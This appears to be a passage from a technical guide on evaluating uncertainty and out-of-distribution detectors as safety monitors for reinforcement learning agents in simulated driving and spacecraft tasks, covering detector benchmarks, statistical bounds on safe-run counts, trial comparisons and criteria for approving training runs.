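*OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) measured this effect with an already trained policy for landing a simulated spacecraft. The study tested eight detectors on nine kinds of fault, such as sensor noise or a stuck engine, each starting a third of the way through the episode. It also ran the detectors on episodes with no fault and labelled the last two-thirds "faulty" anyway. The AUC on these episodes should have been about 0.5, but it was 0.81 for a detector that measures how quickly similar trajectories diverge, and between 0.64 and 0.68 for five others, including ensemble disagreement.

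They propose comparing each score after the fault with the score at the same step of a fault-free run with the same random seed. This comparison lowered the trajectory detector's average AUC from 0.90 to 0.54. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026), a follow-up with finished policies on six tasks, found that eight of 15 detectors produced false signals on fault-free runs. A test of a detector in driving should match location and speed as well as time, because two cars may reach the same bend at different moments.

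A detector can have a high AUC and still raise its alarm late. In the spacecraft tests, the detector with the highest average AUC (0.87) measured errors in predicting the next state. Its alarm came an average of 272 steps after the fault, out of a possible 334, because its threshold was set at the highest score seen in normal validation data. The approver should therefore ask what share of violations had an alarm early enough for the fallback to work.

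*Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* gives such figures for 265 failures in a simulator, using fixed networks trained by imitation. The car drove at up to 30 miles per hour. At that speed, three seconds' warning should be enough to avoid a failure. One alternative to uncertainty estimates was an autoencoder, a network that is trained to reproduce familiar images and gives a high score to any image it reproduces badly.

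| Score | Failures caught, 1 second before | Failures caught, 3 seconds before | Correct alarms, 1 second | Correct alarms, 3 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of 50 | 100% | 84% | 100% | 89% |
| Ensemble of five | 100% | 84% | 81% | 71% |
| Dropout, 32 runs | 98% | 83% | 39% | 34% |
| Autoencoder | 94% | 64% | 67% | 53% |

The ensembles did well, but there is little evidence on false alarms because the normal driving consisted of one sunny lap for each of three groups of tests. The failures came from an existing collection of drives, while the researchers trained new networks to compute the uncertainty. The scores therefore seem to measure how unusual the images were for the new networks, which is weaker evidence about whether the driving network's own uncertainty could predict its failures.

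### Does the intervention prevent violations?

In a simulator, engineers can save the state at each alarm and continue from it twice, once with an intervention such as braking and once without. Suppose 25 of 100 alarms lead to a crash without braking and nine do with braking. If three of those nine would have been safe without braking, then braking prevented 19 crashes and caused three. Reporting only the net reduction of 16 would leave out the crashes that braking caused. If the simulation includes chance events, engineers need to run both versions several times for each alarm.

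Nobody can rewind a real robot like this, so the team should randomly choose which whole sessions use the intervention. Either way, the violation count has to include violations that happened without an alarm.

The test must also allow the intervention to fail. In the obstacle test by Michelmore and colleagues, a car could avoid the collision by braking to a halt anywhere in the 40 metres before the stationary vehicle. Random braking might also have done fairly well, but the test compared the alarm only with no alarm.

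### How many safe runs are enough?

For a policy $\pi$, a safe set $X$ and a horizon of $T$ steps, the safety measure of Michelmore and colleagues, called probabilistic safety, is

$$\eta = P\big(\omega(k) \in X \text{ for all } k \in [0,T] \,\big|\, \pi\big)$$

Here $\omega(k)$ is the state at step $k$ of a run. The safety claim applies only to a given horizon, since a policy that is 99% safe over ten seconds may be much less safe over an hour.

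To estimate $\eta$, let $Z_i$ be 1 if run $i$ stays safe and 0 otherwise, and let $\hat\eta$ be the average over $n$ independent runs. For any positive number $\lambda$, Markov's inequality gives the first step below, and a standard bound for quantities between 0 and 1 (Hoeffding's lemma) gives the second:

$$P(\hat\eta-\eta \ge \theta) \le e^{-\lambda n\theta}\,\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\lambda(Z_1-\eta)}\big]^n \le e^{-\lambda n\theta + n\lambda^2/8}$$

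The right-hand side is smallest at $\lambda = 4\theta$, where it equals $e^{-2n\theta^2}$. Errors in the other direction have the same bound, so the chance of an error larger than $\theta$ either way is at most $2e^{-2n\theta^2}$. Requiring this to be below $\gamma$ gives

$$n > \frac{\ln(2/\gamma)}{2\theta^2}$$

This is the same bound that gave 738 dropout runs per image, so a margin of 0.05 with 95% confidence requires 738 test drives. A margin of 0.001 at the same confidence requires about 1.84 million, because a margin 50 times smaller requires 2,500 times as many test drives.

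Far fewer runs can suffice if none has a violation, because the $3/n$ rule used earlier (the rule of three) then applies. The rule comes from setting $(1-p)^n$, the chance of $n$ safe runs in a row at a violation rate of $p$, to 5%. With no violations in 3,000 independent runs, we can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 0.1%. The general bound gives a margin of 2.5 percentage points for the same 3,000 runs, because it has to cover every possible value of $\eta$.

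One violation in 3,000 raises the upper limit to about 0.16%. The team must therefore fix the number of runs in advance and can't discard a failed series and start again. The runs must also come from the conditions the car will meet, in realistic proportions.

### Why runs of a changing policy don't add up

Suppose an agent updates its policy after every run and completes 3,000 runs without a violation. This is evidence that the average risk of those 3,000 policies was low, but it is weak evidence about the latest one. If the first 2,999 policies had no risk and the last had a 50% risk, there would still be a 50% chance of seeing no violations. The outcomes also aren't independent, because each run affects the next policy.

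One option is to freeze the policy at intervals and test each frozen version in a simulator before it drives on the track. With 20 versions, each needs about 6,000 runs without a violation to show, with 95% confidence across all 20, that its violation rate is below 0.1%. The safeguard also needs retesting if it changes during training. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes safety filters that monitor a system during training, verification and operation, but a filter that passed with one version of the policy may fail with another.

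Each full training run counts as one independent sample of the total harm of training. If five runs finish without a catastrophe, the true catastrophe rate could still be as high as 45% per run, at 95% confidence. Thousands of episodes within those runs don't lower this bound, because episodes in the same run are affected by the same chance events early in learning.

### The roundabout experiment

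The roundabout tests by Michelmore and colleagues show how much a safety figure depends on the test conditions. The tests used fixed networks trained in clear conditions at noon, not agents that were still exploring. The car started about ten metres from the roundabout and had to stay within set boundaries.

| Method | Probability of staying safe (±0.05) | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 0.766 across all weathers | Widely varying steering took the car outside the boundaries |
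| Variational inference | 0.91 across all weathers | The car drifted into the centre lane |
| Dropout | 0.87 without rain, 0.58 with rain included | The car failed badly in the rain |

Dropout was the only one of the three methods with a perfect score in the training weather, but its score wasn't perfect in rain. The sample-size bound covers only random variation within the tested conditions. More clear-noon runs would have narrowed the margin of error for clear noon without adding any information about rain.

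The drop from 0.87 to 0.58 also depends on how much rain the test included. If the overall figure is an average over runs, at least about a third of the runs must have been rainy. At exactly a third, the car would have failed every rainy run, since $\tfrac{2}{3} \times 0.87 = 0.58$. If half the runs were rainy, its safety in rain would have been 0.29. An approver needs a separate figure for each kind of weather, because the average would change with the local climate.

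These results aren't enough to rank the three methods in general. Dropout did best at noon in clear weather but worst overall once the test included rain. The other two methods used the dropout network's image features, which may have helped or hindered them. The order could also change with a different roundabout or another round of training.

The experiment measured how well the networks drove, but a network that drives badly may still give good warnings. Michelmore and colleagues note that the wide variance that hurt the Hamiltonian network in this experiment can be useful for avoiding collisions. They suggest using low safety scores to decide where to collect more data. They also expect that the dropout network would score perfectly if trained in all weather conditions, though they didn't test this.

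### Does total harm fall at the same performance?

Suppose an agent without a warning signal crashes 0.4 times per 1,000 steps and needs 100,000 steps to learn the task, for a total of 40 crashes. With the signal, it crashes half as often but needs 300,000 steps, for a total of 60. A test that stopped both runs after 100,000 steps would count 20 crashes with the signal and 40 without, so the signal would appear to halve the harm even though the agent using it had not yet learned the task.

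The trial should therefore set a performance target in advance and count all harm until the policy reaches it. A run that never reaches the target should count as a failure to learn, even if it was safe. This matters because Kahn and colleagues' real drone stayed below its target performance when it used the uncertainty term. The team should report serious and minor violations separately, and show the worst training run as well as the average.

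Charpentier and colleagues provide some evidence on total failures during training. Their agents chose actions by sampling from either epistemic uncertainty, which leads them to try actions that might turn out well, or estimated noise. On two of the three tasks, agents using epistemic uncertainty finished fewer episodes during training. Charpentier and colleagues count each finished episode as a failure, although a successful landing also ends an episode on the spacecraft task. These agents had fewer failures even though they sought out uncertainty, so faster learning can reduce total failures when each one does little harm. The comparison doesn't show whether avoiding uncertainty would have reduced them further.

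### The comparisons a trial needs

If training is safer with the signal, the cause may be unrelated to uncertainty. A convincing trial therefore includes a comparison to test each plausible alternative explanation.

| Compare the full system with | Alternative explanation |
|---|---|
| No signal | Training would have been as safe anyway |
| The risk estimate alone | Uncertainty adds nothing to predicting harm |
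| Uncertainty alone | The risk estimate does all the work |
| Random interventions at the same rate | Any extra braking would have helped as much |
| A simple novelty detector | A cheap check for unusual observations would do as well |

SEVI's trial covered the first three comparisons but didn't make the versions intervene equally often. Matching the rate takes care because real alarms come in clusters. One solution is to record when the system intervenes in one training run and replay that schedule in another. The second car then brakes as often and for as long, but at moments unrelated to its own uncertainty.

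A simple novelty detector can be hard to outperform. The table shows AUCs from two sets of tests by Mittag and colleagues. All the tests used policies that had finished training and made comparisons at matched times.

| Score | Spacecraft, nine faults | Six tasks, four faults |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble disagreement | 0.720 | 0.864 |
| Distance from the average training state | 0.649 | 0.827 |
| Rarity of the state in the training data | 0.730 | 0.715 |
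| Statistics of the last few observations | 0.839 | 0.898 |
| Error in predicting the next state | 0.874 | 0.917 |

Simple statistics of recent observations did better than ensemble disagreement in both sets. Prediction error did better still, but it requires the next state, so it can't be used to block an action in advance. These ensembles predicted the next state, and a policy's own ensemble might do better or worse. Diaz-Bone and colleagues found that even the type of random prior affects calibration on an artificial regression task, so a result for one design may not apply to another.

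The follow-up also shows that researchers can easily credit the wrong part of a system. Mittag and colleagues built a detector on the idea that faults change how plausible a transition looks forwards compared with backwards. It had the highest AUC of the 15 detectors (0.958), but a version that used only the forward model raised the alarm sooner, and its AUC wasn't significantly different. The improvements came from ordinary techniques such as smoothing the score over 20 steps, and the team recommends the simpler version.

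Repeating the whole procedure with ten policies per task also mattered. In a pilot with one policy and no matching by time, information about the agent's actions seemed to raise the AUC by 0.09, but the gain was only 0.01 with ten policies and matched times.

### Harmless novelty and familiar danger

If every unfamiliar road in a trial is dangerous, the trial can't show whether the signal responds to harm or to novelty. Engineers should add harmless changes, such as fresh road markings or different roadside buildings, and count the extra interventions. They should also check whether these interventions stop after a few safe visits.

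The opposite test uses danger in familiar conditions, such as the much-driven crossing where pedestrians sometimes step out. Uncertainty alone will probably miss this danger, so the test shows whether the risk estimate catches it. The 2024 driving study partly did this by running faulty networks in the sunny weather used for training. Three seconds before failure, the autoencoder caught 41% of these cases and the ensemble of five caught 81%. In extreme weather, the autoencoder caught 89% and the ensemble caught 100%, but 70% of the autoencoder's alarms were correct, compared with 43% of the ensemble's. Testing only in bad weather would have made the autoencoder look much better than it was.

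Some faults are hard to detect because each observation looks normal on its own. In the spacecraft tests, one fault replaced the current readings with readings from up to ten steps earlier. The best detector had an AUC of only 0.70, and its alarm came an average of 323 steps after the fault. A driving trial should include delayed camera images, because the uncertainty estimate may stay low when the images are half a second old, even if the car has already entered a bend that they show ahead.

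### Grounds for refusing approval

An approver should refuse the training run if any of these applies:

- All the evidence comes from fixed or finished policies, with no complete training runs.
- Nobody has tested the score on unfamiliar states with as little data as the agent will have at the start.
- The trial has no random interventions at the same rate, or no simple novelty detector.
- Crashes per step fell, but total harm didn't, or the policy never reached the target performance.
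- The claimed violation rate is lower than the number of independent runs can support, or the count pools different policies.
- The team hasn't tested the fallback from the states in which it would take over.
- A single violation would be unacceptable, and only the learned signal stands in its way.
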